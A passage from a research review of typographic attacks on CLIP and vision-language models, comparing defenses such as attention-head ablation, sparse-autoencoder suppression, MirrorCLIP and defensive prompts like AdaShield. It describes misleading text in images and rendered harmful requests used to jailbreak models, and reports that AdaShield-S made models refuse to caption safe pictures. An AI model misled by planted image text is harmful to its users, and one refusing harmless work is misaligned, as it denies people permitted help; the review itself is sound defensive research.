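On 110 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, PAINT's typographic patch raised a large CLIP model's accuracy by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point. The training pictures had digital text, and none of the objects or words in the photographs matched a SUN397 category, so the encoder had learned more than to ignore particular words. The test was fairly easy, though, because the model only had to choose between the object and the written word. Wang and colleagues report that PAINT raised accuracy on the same photographs by only 8 points, from 50.0% to 58.2%. They used a smaller CLIP model, which may explain much of the difference. Ilharco and colleagues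 found that larger models were easier to mislead with text but also easier to patch.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Both teams worked with OpenAI's original CLIP models, and neither defense fixed the problem in later models, which Westerhoff and colleagues still found vulnerable in 2025.

### Letter shapes and word meanings

"Reading" may mean recognizing the shapes of letters or knowing what the word means. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, asked which of these image encoders represent. Their dataset, ToT, contains pairs of synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and pairs of paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning. An encoder that represents meaning should place synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" close together, while one that represents appearance should do the same with paronyms such as "desert" and "dessert".

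Wang and Ma followed the words in a picture through the layers of an image encoder. At each layer they measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies. Points along a bent wire, for example, have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to locate a point along the wire. A falling intrinsic dimension means the encoder is compressing what it has extracted.

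In the early layers, appearance and meaning compete. Later, intrinsic dimension falls and the encoder gets better at telling meanings apart, mostly because it gets better at telling similar spellings apart. Clear differences in meaning appear only in the final block. Before that, the encoder treats a word largely as a visual texture. Wang and Ma therefore fine-tune only the final part of the encoder to help it distinguish meaningful words from meaningless text patterns, and report that this makes it more robust to typographic attacks.

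The order in which models learn fits this account. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025), Park, Chun and colleagues found that a model's ability to recognize what a picture shows grows steadily from the start of training, while its ability to read text in the picture appears abruptly and much later. The ability to match pictures with images of the corresponding words develops even more slowly. This is only indirect evidence that reading and recognition are separable, because abilities that emerge at different times could still use the same parts of the network. *Dyslexify* (2025) offers more direct evidence by locating individual components that carry information about written text.

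These findings give the projection mixed support. A separate written part is plausible if it consists of letter shapes, and CLIP's success with nonsense strings also suggests one. But the word "clock" on a mug misleads CLIP because it resembles the caption for a clock, and that resemblance involves meaning. W acts on the encoder's output, where the word's meaning may already have merged with the evidence for the object. Removing the spelling would then leave some of the meaning. The results of Materzyńska and colleagues are consistent with this. With the projection, CLIP can match hardly any written words to typed ones, yet adding a word to a picture still lowers its score by almost 10 points. Part of that drop could come from the added text covering some of the object.

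### The cost to reading

Removing the written part also removes the ability to read text, which people want. In the projection's own tests, performance fell from 76.3% to 1.4% on a task much simpler than answering questions about photographed text. Materzyńska and colleagues intended this result because they wanted to find out whether reading and recognition could be separated.

Ilharco and colleagues didn't test whether CLIP could still read after the typographic patch. The small loss on ImageNet is little evidence either way, because naming the main object in an ImageNet picture seldom requires reading. Wang and Ma's fine-tuning has a different aim, which is to help the model distinguish words from text-like patterns. This need not make the model read any worse, but only a test on reading tasks could confirm that it doesn't.

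Wang and colleagues tried to keep both the visual and the written parts with MirrorCLIP, a method that needs no training. It encodes each picture as it is and again flipped left to right. Flipping leaves an object such as a mug recognizable to CLIP but usually makes writing unreadable. If the vector is a sum of two parts, the original is **v** + **t** and the flipped one is **v** + **t′**, where **t′** carries no useful meaning. Subtracting one from the other removes **v** and leaves mainly the writing. MirrorCLIP does this for most of the 512 numbers in the vector and keeps the original value wherever flipping changes the sign. For the visual vector, it starts with the flipped picture's vector and adds the numbers from the original whose sign stays the same, so that the method also handles pictures that are already mirrored.

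The scores below are percentages. The attacked column gives the average across ten digital and three photographed collections, and the last column gives accuracy at naming the written word in the three photographed collections.

| Vector | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 37.6 | 36.4 |
| Visual | 62.0 | 54.4 | 5.3 |
| Textual | 3.5 | 0.8 | 72.5 |
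| Flipped picture alone | 61.4 | 56.0 | 0.6 |

The textual vector is good evidence for the claim. It comes from a subtraction that should cancel the object, and with it CLIP reads twice as well as with the original vector and recognizes almost nothing. The visual vector is weaker evidence, because the flipped picture alone does slightly better on attacked images. Most of the protection therefore comes from a second picture that CLIP can't read rather than from dividing up the first. When the team split the original vector by sign and kept only the supposedly visual numbers, CLIP still named 23% of the written words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two parts are too entangled to separate completely.

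A developer who can produce both vectors has to choose one for each task. A photo library can choose for each search, as with Defense-Prefix, but a VLM has to handle any question about the picture. The projection also doesn't fit most VLMs, because they take many vectors from inside the encoder instead of the single one that CLIP compares with captions. A patched encoder would fit, but any reading ability it had lost would be missing for every question, unless the encoder took an instruction about what to look for.

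## Switching off the attention heads that carry written text

*Dyslexify* (ICLR 2026) finds the attention heads in CLIP that pass written words along and switches off only those, without changing any weights. PAINT, by contrast, changes weights throughout the image encoder, and the "forget to spell" projection works only on the encoder's final output.

### How a word reaches the image vector

Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture. All these vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the encoder then converts the class token into the image vector **x**, which CLIP compares with the captions.

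Each layer contains a small network that processes every vector separately, and attention heads that move information between vectors. To update the class token, a head gives every vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds the weighted average of what the vectors contain to the class token. A note reading "clock" covers only a few patches, so the word can affect **x** only if some head copies it into the class token.

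To find out where this happens, *Dyslexify* trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer of five CLIP-type models, one to name the object in the picture and the other to name the word written on it. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually across the layers. The word probe's accuracy was low in the first half of the network, then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the last layer. Attention layers tended to raise the accuracy of both probes and feed-forward layers tended to lower it, so *Dyslexify* looked for the cause among the attention heads.

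### Which heads Dyslexify removes

The team added text in a known position to 10,000 photographs that had little text of their own. For each head, they measured how much of the attention on patches went to the text:

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here A_t(x) is the weight the head gives to patch t of picture x when it updates the class token. If a head gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.5 to the text patches and 0.3 to the object patches, that picture contributes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625, to the head's score. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. They were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved sharply only after the layers that contain them.

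The score only ranks the heads. Dyslexify tests them in that order, switching each one off together with those it has already chosen. It adds the head to the chosen set if this raises accuracy on attacked pictures and skips it otherwise. The search ends after ten skips in a row, or before adding a head that would bring accuracy on clean pictures at least one percentage point below the original model's. Switching a head off means setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving its contributions to the patches unchanged.

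The search chose 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the defense. The clean and attacked pictures come from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The reading test uses IIIT5K, the collection of cropped words from the previous section, and provides a short list of candidate words for each picture.

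| Model | Clean | Attacked | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4, 75.0 | 46.9, 66.8 | 55.5, 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 79.8, 79.5 | 51.9, 72.2 | 65.8, 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 83.7, 83.4 | 54.1, 75.3 | 63.5, 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 83.2, 82.6 | 46.7, 68.8 | 65.1, 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1, 84.7 | 61.9, 78.6 | 74.8, 54.5 |

The largest gain on attacked pictures is 22.06 points, for ViT-G. The added words had lowered that model's score by 36.5 points, so the defense recovers about 60% of the loss. This is a fairly easy test because the attacked pictures resemble the ones used to guide the search. On RTA-100, whose labels the search never used, the five models gained between 12 and 17 points.

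Every model lost less than 1 point of accuracy on clean ImageNet-100, but the search enforces roughly that limit on the training images. It sets no limit for other datasets, and ViT-L lost 1.2 points on food photographs and 1.7 on aircraft types.

The models retain between 45% (ViT-B) and 81% (ViT-H) of their performance on the reading test. Even those that lose the most can still read some words, so some text reaches the class token by routes other than the chosen heads. *Dyslexify* recommends these models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

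Diagnosis from skin photographs might be such a case. The team chose the heads using one collection, ISIC2019, then tested WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions, on that collection and three others. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Clean | Clean, with defense | Attacked | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
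| BCN20k | 32.0 | 32.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 40.2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

On the Melanoma collection, the defense recovers 19.3 of the 22 points lost. On HAM10k, where the model chooses among seven diagnoses, the defense recovers less than a third of the loss. The model was right only about a third of the time on HAM10k to begin with. The words in this test were added digitally, so the results don't measure how often writing would mislead such a model in a clinic. The defense may be less suitable for X-rays, because they often carry printed markers such as "R".

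### Moving attention instead of deleting the head

The team also tried a more gradual intervention, which keeps the head but moves its attention. It sets the class token's weight to a chosen value α and shrinks all the patch weights by the same factor, so that the total is still 1:

$$a'_0 = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{j\geq 1} a_j} \quad (i \geq 1)$$

Index 0 is the class token, and the other indices are patches. The head in the earlier example puts 0.2 of its attention on the class token, 0.5 on text patches and 0.3 on object patches. At α = 0.6, the class token's weight rises to 0.6 and the patches' total weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Each patch weight therefore halves, leaving 0.25 on text patches and 0.15 on object patches. At α = 1, all the attention goes to the class token, and the head copies nothing from the picture.

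The ratio of text to object is 5 to 3 both before and after the change, so the formula reduces the head's information about the object by the same proportion as its information about the text. The intervention works only if the chosen heads carry little other information that CLIP needs.

Raising α in the chosen heads steadily weakened the attack, and lowering it made the attack stronger. This is good evidence that the heads cause the errors and don't merely respond to text. Even without intervention, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B shifts its attention in a similar way, putting more on the patches when a picture contains writing and more on the class token when it doesn't. The team found watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures that drew high patch attention from this head.

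### Telling what a head carries from where its attention goes

An attention head can put most of its weight on text patches and still pass on something other than the word. In two papers, a group at the University of Virginia therefore looks for lexical heads, which mainly carry information about written text, by examining what each head passes on.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* does this with a normalized Text Attribution Score. A head's output is a vector, and a feature is a direction in the space of such vectors. Let Vⱼ be the strength of the feature in patch j. The strength in the head's output is then F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ, where Aⱼ is the attention weight. Slightly raising the raw attention score sⱼ, from which a softmax computes the weights, changes F at the rate

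$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

The rate is positive when a patch carries more of the feature than the weighted average. The method sets negative rates to zero and averages the rest separately over the text patches and all other patches. If these averages are P_text and P_rest, the score is

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{P_{\text{text}}}{P_{\text{text}} + P_{\text{rest}}}$$

Suppose a picture has just one text patch and one object patch, and the head has the same weights as before. The table gives invented strengths for two features.

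| | Class token | Text patch | Object patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strength of feature A | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rate for feature A | −0.29 | 0.275 | 0.015 |
| Strength of feature B | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rate for feature B | −0.17 | −0.175 | 0.345 |

Feature A gets 0.275/0.29 ≈ 0.95, and feature B gets 0. Dyslexify's score would be 0.625 in both cases, because it uses only the attention weights.

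The method still needs features to test, so it draws directions at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. Most have no clear meaning, but a reasonable number of draws should include some that line up with written text, because a single head's output has far fewer dimensions than the full vectors that pass between layers. The method averages the scores of all the directions for each head and selects heads that are more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. This requires 1,280 unlabeled pictures with added text and takes less than a minute per model on one graphics processor. Dyslexify's search took between one and seven hours with the full ImageNet-100 training set, although its team reports that a much smaller sample yields nearly the same heads.

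The threshold has little effect on accuracy unless it selects too few heads to switch off. On ViT-H, switching off 24 heads gave 75.9% accuracy on RTA-100, 15 gave 76.3%, and 4 gave only 66.5%.

### A dictionary for each head

Random directions are a cheap substitute for learned ones. The usual way to learn them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector **h** as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

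$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{n}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

The vectors **n**ⱼ are the dictionary entries, **b** is a constant, and most of the activations fⱼ are zero for any one picture. Because so few entries are active at a time, each often corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as blond hair or lettering. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, learned such dictionaries for every layer of a CLIP encoder. They suppressed the entries that responded to text and reported the best defense against typographic attacks at that time. Suppression worked best in the middle layers. Only about 10 to 15% of the entries had a clear effect when used to control CLIP's output more generally.

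Their dictionaries describe a layer's combined output, so an entry can combine contributions from several heads. In the later of the two Virginia papers, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) learned a separate set of entries for each head in the last fifth of the layers, so each entry belongs to only one head. They learned these dictionaries from unlabeled ImageNet pictures and scored each head by averaging over its entries.

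One of their two scores is the Text Attribution Score, now applied to learned entries. The other, the Clarity Score, doesn't require pictures with added text. For each entry c, it takes the N pictures that activate the entry and averages the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors xᵢ over all pairs:

$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j)$$

An entry for Siamese cats scores high because it is active on many similar pictures, while an entry for lettering scores low because it is active on product labels, book covers and engraved plaques, which have little else in common. In the paper's clear-cut examples for the smallest model, one object entry scored 0.70 and one lettering entry scored 0.23. The method switches off heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

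Liu and colleagues found a weakness in this score that comes from CLIP. If the pictures used for scoring contain only a few different words, CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, so an entry for lettering looks as coherent as an entry for cats. When five words recurred across the pictures, the score's correlation with the measured effect of switching off each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the smallest model, and from 0.28 to 0 in a larger one. Using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, to compare the same pictures solved the problem.

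The dictionary seems to add little to the Text Attribution Score. Ranking heads directly by the rates predicted the effect of switching them off slightly better than ranking them with the dictionary. Replacing real words with scrambled characters also left the ranking almost unchanged in the smallest model (correlation 0.98). These heads evidently respond to the shapes of writing rather than its meaning, which fits Wang and Ma's finding that the encoder treats words as textures until late in the network.

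### A gate for unusually active heads

Switching off a head permanently also affects pictures that contain no writing. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate, which first measures how large a head's contribution φ(x) to the class token is on pictures without text. If the mean there is μ and the standard deviation σ, the gate switches the head off for a new picture only when

$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

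Suppose the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the threshold θ is 1. A contribution of 2.9 is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the gate switches the head off. A contribution of 2.2 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so the gate leaves the head on.

The gate helps most when keeping the heads off permanently does the most damage. On ViT-bigG, permanently switching off the heads chosen by Clarity Score lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.3 points, compared with 0.4 points with the gate. However, the gate also reduced the gain on RTA-100 from about 14 points to 10.

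The gate reduces the performance loss on pictures without writing, but it doesn't distinguish a false label from a shop sign. When a user asks what is written on a sign, the sign may activate the gate and impair CLIP's ability to read it.

### The defenses side by side

Liu and colleagues compared their variants with Defense-Prefix, which puts a learned token before each class name, and with Dyslexify. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five encoders of different sizes. The last column covers 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image editor added text that suits the scene, such as neon signs and billboards.

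| Defense | Clean | RTA-100 | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0 | 68.5 | not tested |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |
| Text Attribution Score with gate | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.2 |

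All the defenses help considerably against typographic attacks and lower accuracy on clean images by at most about 1 point. The best new variant gains 15.7 points on RTA-100, compared with 8.5 for Defense-Prefix.

Its lead over Dyslexify is less certain, because Liu and colleagues ran the older defenses themselves from the released code. The lead is 4.7 points over their rerun but only 2.3 over the results published by Dyslexify's own team, which used more data. Rerun results also vary between papers by the same group. On RTA-100 with the ViT-g encoder, Dyslexify scores 59.9% in this paper and 67.0% in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. The new variant beats Dyslexify's published numbers by 3 to 7 points on the three largest encoders but trails them by 3 on ViT-L.

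The paper also reports results on the Disentangling and PAINT photographs, and its headline gain of 46.9 points is for one encoder on the Disentangling set. The comparison with the two older defenses isn't exact, because their percentages are consistent with test sets of 180 and 103 pictures, while those for the new variants are consistent with 160 and 110. Rankings can also change easily on sets this small. *Dyslexify* reports its own comparison with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L, in which the prefix scored 22 points higher on the Disentangling set and 9 points lower on RTA-100.

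Learning a dictionary doesn't clearly help either. The Text Attribution Score averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 with random directions, about a percentage point higher than with learned entries.

The choice of heads matters, at least when CLIP is used as a classifier. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. Switching off the random sets changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5 and +8 points on average, and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 4 to 12 points. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 13 to 23 points. On the largest encoder, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one.

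A much simpler defense did better than Dyslexify in the paper's own tests. It used OCR software to find the text in each picture and blurred that text before CLIP processed the picture. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures was 76.8% with blurring and 72.4% with Dyslexify, and blurring changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. However, the added words were in ordinary printed typefaces, which text detectors presumably find easily. Blurring also requires an OCR pass for every picture, whereas switching off heads adds no work after the initial search.

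### The same encoders inside a full VLM

Dyslexify removes text only from the class token and leaves the patch vectors unchanged. VLMs usually pass the patch vectors to their language model, and many have no class token, so the Dyslexify paper warns that the protection may not carry over to VLMs such as LLaVA.

The Virginia group therefore set the entire output of the selected heads to zero for every patch. They searched for lexical heads in each VLM's own encoder and tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text. The results below, from Liu and colleagues, show percent accuracy without the defense, followed in parentheses by the change in points with it.

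| Model | Clean | Easy attacks | Medium attacks | Hard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6 (0.0) | 49.9 (+2.4) | 48.7 (+1.1) | 46.1 (+1.4) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9 (+0.3) | 74.1 (+1.7) | 71.3 (+2.2) | 64.5 (+1.6) |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3 (0.0) | 63.6 (+0.1) | 60.7 (0.0) | 50.3 (−0.1) |

The easy attacks lower Gemma-3 12B's accuracy by almost 45 points compared with clean pictures, and the defense recovers 2.4 of those points. The gain on Qwen3-VL is also small, though statistically significant. InternVL3.5's accuracy hardly changes. The abstract of *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* calls its gains on the same benchmark substantial, but they range from 0.01 to 1.73 points when averaged over the three levels of difficulty.

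Even these small gains may not depend on which heads are switched off. On Gemma-3 12B, switching off the same number of randomly selected heads worked as well on the easy and medium attacks. The chosen heads did better only on the hard attacks, by 28 questions out of 3,166, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that their selection beats a random one in VLMs.

The difference from CLIP probably arises because a patch showing part of a word contains the letter shapes from the start, so the language model can receive them without any head copying them elsewhere. Removing a few late heads can keep the text from reaching the class token, but the language model still receives it through the patches. In a preliminary test by Westerhoff and colleagues, a less susceptible encoder brought no clear gain inside a VLM, which is consistent with this explanation.

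### Where an encoder that reads poorly is good enough

Switching off heads requires access to the encoder's internal computation. Anyone who downloads a CLIP model has this access. Customers of a commercial VLM lack it, so they can't switch off heads or add soft prompts, but they could still blur the text in an image before submitting it.

The intervention is easy to reverse because the weights stay the same. A developer could keep one copy of the encoder and switch the heads off only for tasks that don't involve reading. Unlike Defense-Prefix, switching off heads changes the image vectors, so a photo library would have to store two vectors per picture, one for finding objects and one for finding text.

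Switching off these heads best suits classifiers with a fixed task in which text should never affect the answer, such as sorting products by type. It suits general-purpose VLMs poorly because their users will ask about menus and forms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method impairs some legitimate reading, but they didn't measure how much, and they tested VLMs only on questions where the model should ignore the text. To read text only when the question requires it, a VLM would need an encoder that responds to the question, like the one in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), which accepts typed instructions to read or ignore the text in an image.

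## Prompts that tell a model to distrust text in images

Customers who can't change a commercial VLM's internals can still add defensive instructions to their questions. These instructions can be used with any model that accepts text, and they don't alter the image. Developers can remove them when a task requires reading text in the image. Researchers have tried four kinds of defensive prompt.

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Attack it addresses |
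|---|---|---|
| Ignore text | Answer as if the picture contained no writing | Misleading labels |
| Describe first | Describe what the picture shows, then answer | Misleading labels |
| Inspect first | Report suspicious text or logos, then answer with that report in view | Misleading labels |
| Check for harm | Judge the picture and the question together, then refuse or answer | Harmful rendered requests |

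None of these prompts targets instructions embedded in images. Developers use separate warnings for those, telling the model that text in an image is not a command. The prompts also differ in how they affect legitimate reading. A model that obeys an ignore-text prompt can't tell a user what a label says, but a description or an inspection report can include the label's wording. A harm check requires the model to read a request before judging it.

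### Describing the picture before answering

Cheng and colleagues ran an early test of the first two kinds, mainly on LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They printed a wrong answer on each of 1,570 pictures and asked multiple-choice questions about objects, colors, the number of items and everyday knowledge. When the model had to answer immediately with a letter, the printed words lowered its accuracy by 42.07 percentage points. The best prompt reduced this loss to 13.90 points. The table shows accuracy in percent and the loss in points.

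| Prompt | Clean | Attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.3 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Focus on visual features, answer directly | 88.6 | 57.0 | 31.6 |
| The same, plus ignore text | 87.1 | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Describe, then answer | 93.4 | 69.3 | 24.1 |
| The same, plus ignore text | 93.0 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| Describe in detail, add missed details, then answer | 92.3 | 74.0 | 18.2 |
| The same, plus ignore text | 92.0 | 78.1 | 13.9 |

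Telling the model to ignore text reduced the loss by only 1.5 points when the model answered directly, but by 8.4 points when it first wrote a short description. However, the instruction was just a brief phrase at the end of the prompt, and a more explicit one might have worked better.

A description probably helps because each part of a VLM's reply depends on what the model has already written. Once the reply contains "a white ceramic mug with a handle", the language model has evidence for the mug in words as well as in the image vectors. Cheng and colleagues support this explanation with attention maps for a few examples, which show the final answer drawing heavily on words from the description. But their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the prompts helped by giving the model a chance to reason before answering. Accuracy rose by about 5 points even on clean pictures.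 Testing a prompt that let the model reason without describing anything would have separated the two effects.

With two other models, asking for a description also worked better than telling the model to focus on visual features. The focusing prompt barely reduced LLaVA-1.6's loss, from 32.8 to 32.4 points, while the longest describing prompt reduced it to 11.3. InstructBLIP's loss fell from 27.1 to 26.3 points with the focusing prompt and to 13.0 with the longest describing prompt. However, one describing prompt lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on colors in clean pictures from 86.2% to 76.9%.

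LLaVA-1.5's remaining loss averages 13.90 points but varies widely by task, from 5.6 points for colors and 11.3 for objects to 18.7 for counting and 20.0 for everyday knowledge. A general description usually mentions the main objects and their colors but seldom gives an exact count, so it may contain nothing that contradicts the printed number.

These figures come from models from 2023 and early 2024. Even among those, changing the model could make more difference than adding a prompt, since MiniGPT4-v2 lost only 5.5 points on the same pictures without a defensive prompt. The tests of the prompts also included no questions that required reading, so they don't measure how well the models retain their ability to read text in images.

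### Artifact-aware Prompting

Cheng and colleagues gave CLIP extra captions that mentioned the word written in each picture. This improved accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures by 30% for a smaller model and 58% for a larger one. But they wrote the captions knowing which false word each picture contained, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) proposes Artifact-aware Prompting, where an artifact is any text or logo that misleads the model. For a model such as CLIP, OCR finds the text, a second detector finds logos, and the system adds a description of both to the candidate captions. If the image shows a mug with a note that reads "clock", the captions become "a photo of a mug with the word 'clock' written on it" and "a photo of a clock with the word 'clock' written on it". Both captions match the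 writing, so the model should choose between them based on the object.

In the earlier invented example, the attacked mug had a similarity of 0.26 with "mug" and 0.29 with "clock". If the longer captions change these to 0.31 and 0.30, "mug" leads by 1 after multiplication by 100, which gives it a probability of about 73%. The method needs an accurate description, because a misread word would leave "clock" with part of its original advantage.

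As a defense, Qraitem and colleagues prompted LLaVA to describe any text or graphics in the picture as part of its answer. Across the models they tested, attack success fell by up to 15% compared with ordinary prompts. Text attacks remained the most effective even with the defense, but wordless logos were the hardest to counter, perhaps because a short description captures a logo less completely than it does a word.

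Lu and colleagues tested the method more broadly in August 2026, as the main comparison for QuISE, their own method, which rewrites text in the image. In their two-step version of the prompt, the VLM first inspects the picture for suspicious text or logos, then answers with its findings available. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three test sets and on all 8,558 attacked inputs, which also include SCAM pictures with digital text. The last two columns are percentages.

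| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated | All | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +6.9 | +11.4 | +1.9 | +5.2 | 18.8 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | −6.0 | +7.4 | +3.1 | +2.4 | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | +10.8 | +21.4 | +6.2 | +11.9 | 29.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.5 | +6.6 | −4.0 | −0.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

The prompt corrects between a fifth and a third of the errors at best, and it creates new ones. GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.9% because the prompt corrected about 365 wrong answers but made about 435 right ones wrong, as calculated from the published rates.

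The overall figures depend heavily on the self-generated attacks, which make up more than half of the inputs. GPT-4.1-mini lost only on this set and gained on the others. The misleading text in these attacks may pass inspection because it fits the context, and the inspection report may strengthen the attack by repeating the false text in the typed part of the input. InternVL3.5, by contrast, gained 23.4 points on SCAM's digital words, which are unrelated to the object beside them. A developer who expects mostly stray labels could reasonably use the prompt with that model.

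The prompt leaves the image intact, so it should interfere less with legitimate reading than erasing text would. Lu and colleagues claim that their method retains more performance than deletion does on clean text-reading questions, but they do not claim that it retains more than Artifact-aware Prompting does.

### AdaShield and the check for harm

In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed prompts for rendered requests, where the typed question may look harmless because the harmful part is in the picture. Their fixed prompt, AdaShield-S, goes before the user's question and tells the model to examine the picture for harmful text or objects, then consider the picture and the question together. If the model finds harm, it must answer "I am sorry". Otherwise it should carry out the request, an instruction the team added to reduce refusals of harmless requests. In their experience,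 the defense worked only if the prompt specified how to refuse.

AdaShield-S did less well on requests about law, finance and health, where a general rule against harm gives little guidance. The team therefore built AdaShield-A, which assembles a collection of specialized prompts:

1. The VLM receives a harmful example with the current defense prompt.
2. If the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, a second language model reads the failed prompt and the reply, and writes a new prompt.
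3. The system repeats this until the VLM refuses, then tests the successful prompt on other examples.
4. It rewords the prompts that pass and stores each with the request that produced it.

For a new input, AdaShield-A retrieves the defense prompt whose stored request is most similar to it. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which uses AdaShield-A as a baseline, explains that the system can omit the prompt when no stored request is similar enough. This avoids adding a defense prompt to harmless questions, but it would also leave unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests without one.

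The original tests showed very large reductions in attack success rates. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces these rates, in percent, first without and then with AdaShield-A.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.5, 10.5 | 75.8, 15.2 |
| CogVLM | 85.2, 0.0 | 83.6, 1.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.7, 0.0 | 65.8, 0.0 |

*MMJ-Bench* (2024) separately tested the prompts on six models. On MM-SafetyBench, the average attack success rate fell from 22.2% to 3.5% with the fixed prompt and to 2.0% with the adaptive version. These results confirm that the prompts work on this kind of attack, but the adaptive version lowered the average rate by only 1.5 points more than the fixed prompt. On LLaVA-1.6 it did worse than the fixed prompt, with a rate of 2.9% against 0.5%. The undefended rate is far below the 66 to 84% in the original tests, so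 the absolute rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

Measured attack success can depend heavily on how researchers detect refusals. Many studies, including AdaShield's, search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Guo and colleagues told three VLMs to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". Measured attack success on FigStep fell almost to zero, even though the prompt told the models to answer. On harmless questions, the same prompt made InternVL2 appear to refuse 100% of the time, while its accuracy dropped only slightly. They also found that keyword searches and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, agreed about as often as chance would predict.

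AdaShield tells the model to use the phrase that counts as success, and it selects its adaptive prompts by the same criterion. Its refusals may well be genuine, but a keyword count can't show that they are.

Guo and colleagues found a second problem when they tried AdaShield-S on harmless inputs. The models often refused to caption safe pictures and to answer typed questions stripped of all harmful content. Some of those questions depended on a picture that had also been removed, so refusing to answer them could be correct, but this does not explain the refusals to caption safe pictures. The AdaShield paper reports no loss of general ability on standard tasks, which suggests that those tasks are poor at detecting this kind of overcaution.

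Later designs try to tailor the check to each input. *RapGuard* (2024) points out that a fixed prompt can miss harm that arises only from the combination of image and text, such as a picture of a child with a question about wine. It has the model analyze the possible risks first, then builds a defense prompt from that analysis. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a classifier to choose a prompt for the type of harm and to decide whether to block the request, reframe it or pass it on. The paper reports fewer successful attacks across five benchmarks and five models, with no loss of usefulness.

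### Why an instruction may not be enough

Prompting a model to distrust text in images works only if the model can distinguish that text from other evidence, can follow an instruction about it, and gives the instruction more weight than the text when choosing its answer.

There is good evidence that models can tell text from the rest of an image when they only have to notice writing. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, LLaVA could correctly report the word printed on a picture. That ability is enough to follow a prompt to ignore all text. A prompt to inspect the text is harder to follow, because the model has to decide which text is false. A false label that suits the scene is harder to catch than a note reading "clock" on a mug, because it doesn't conflict with the rest of the picture.

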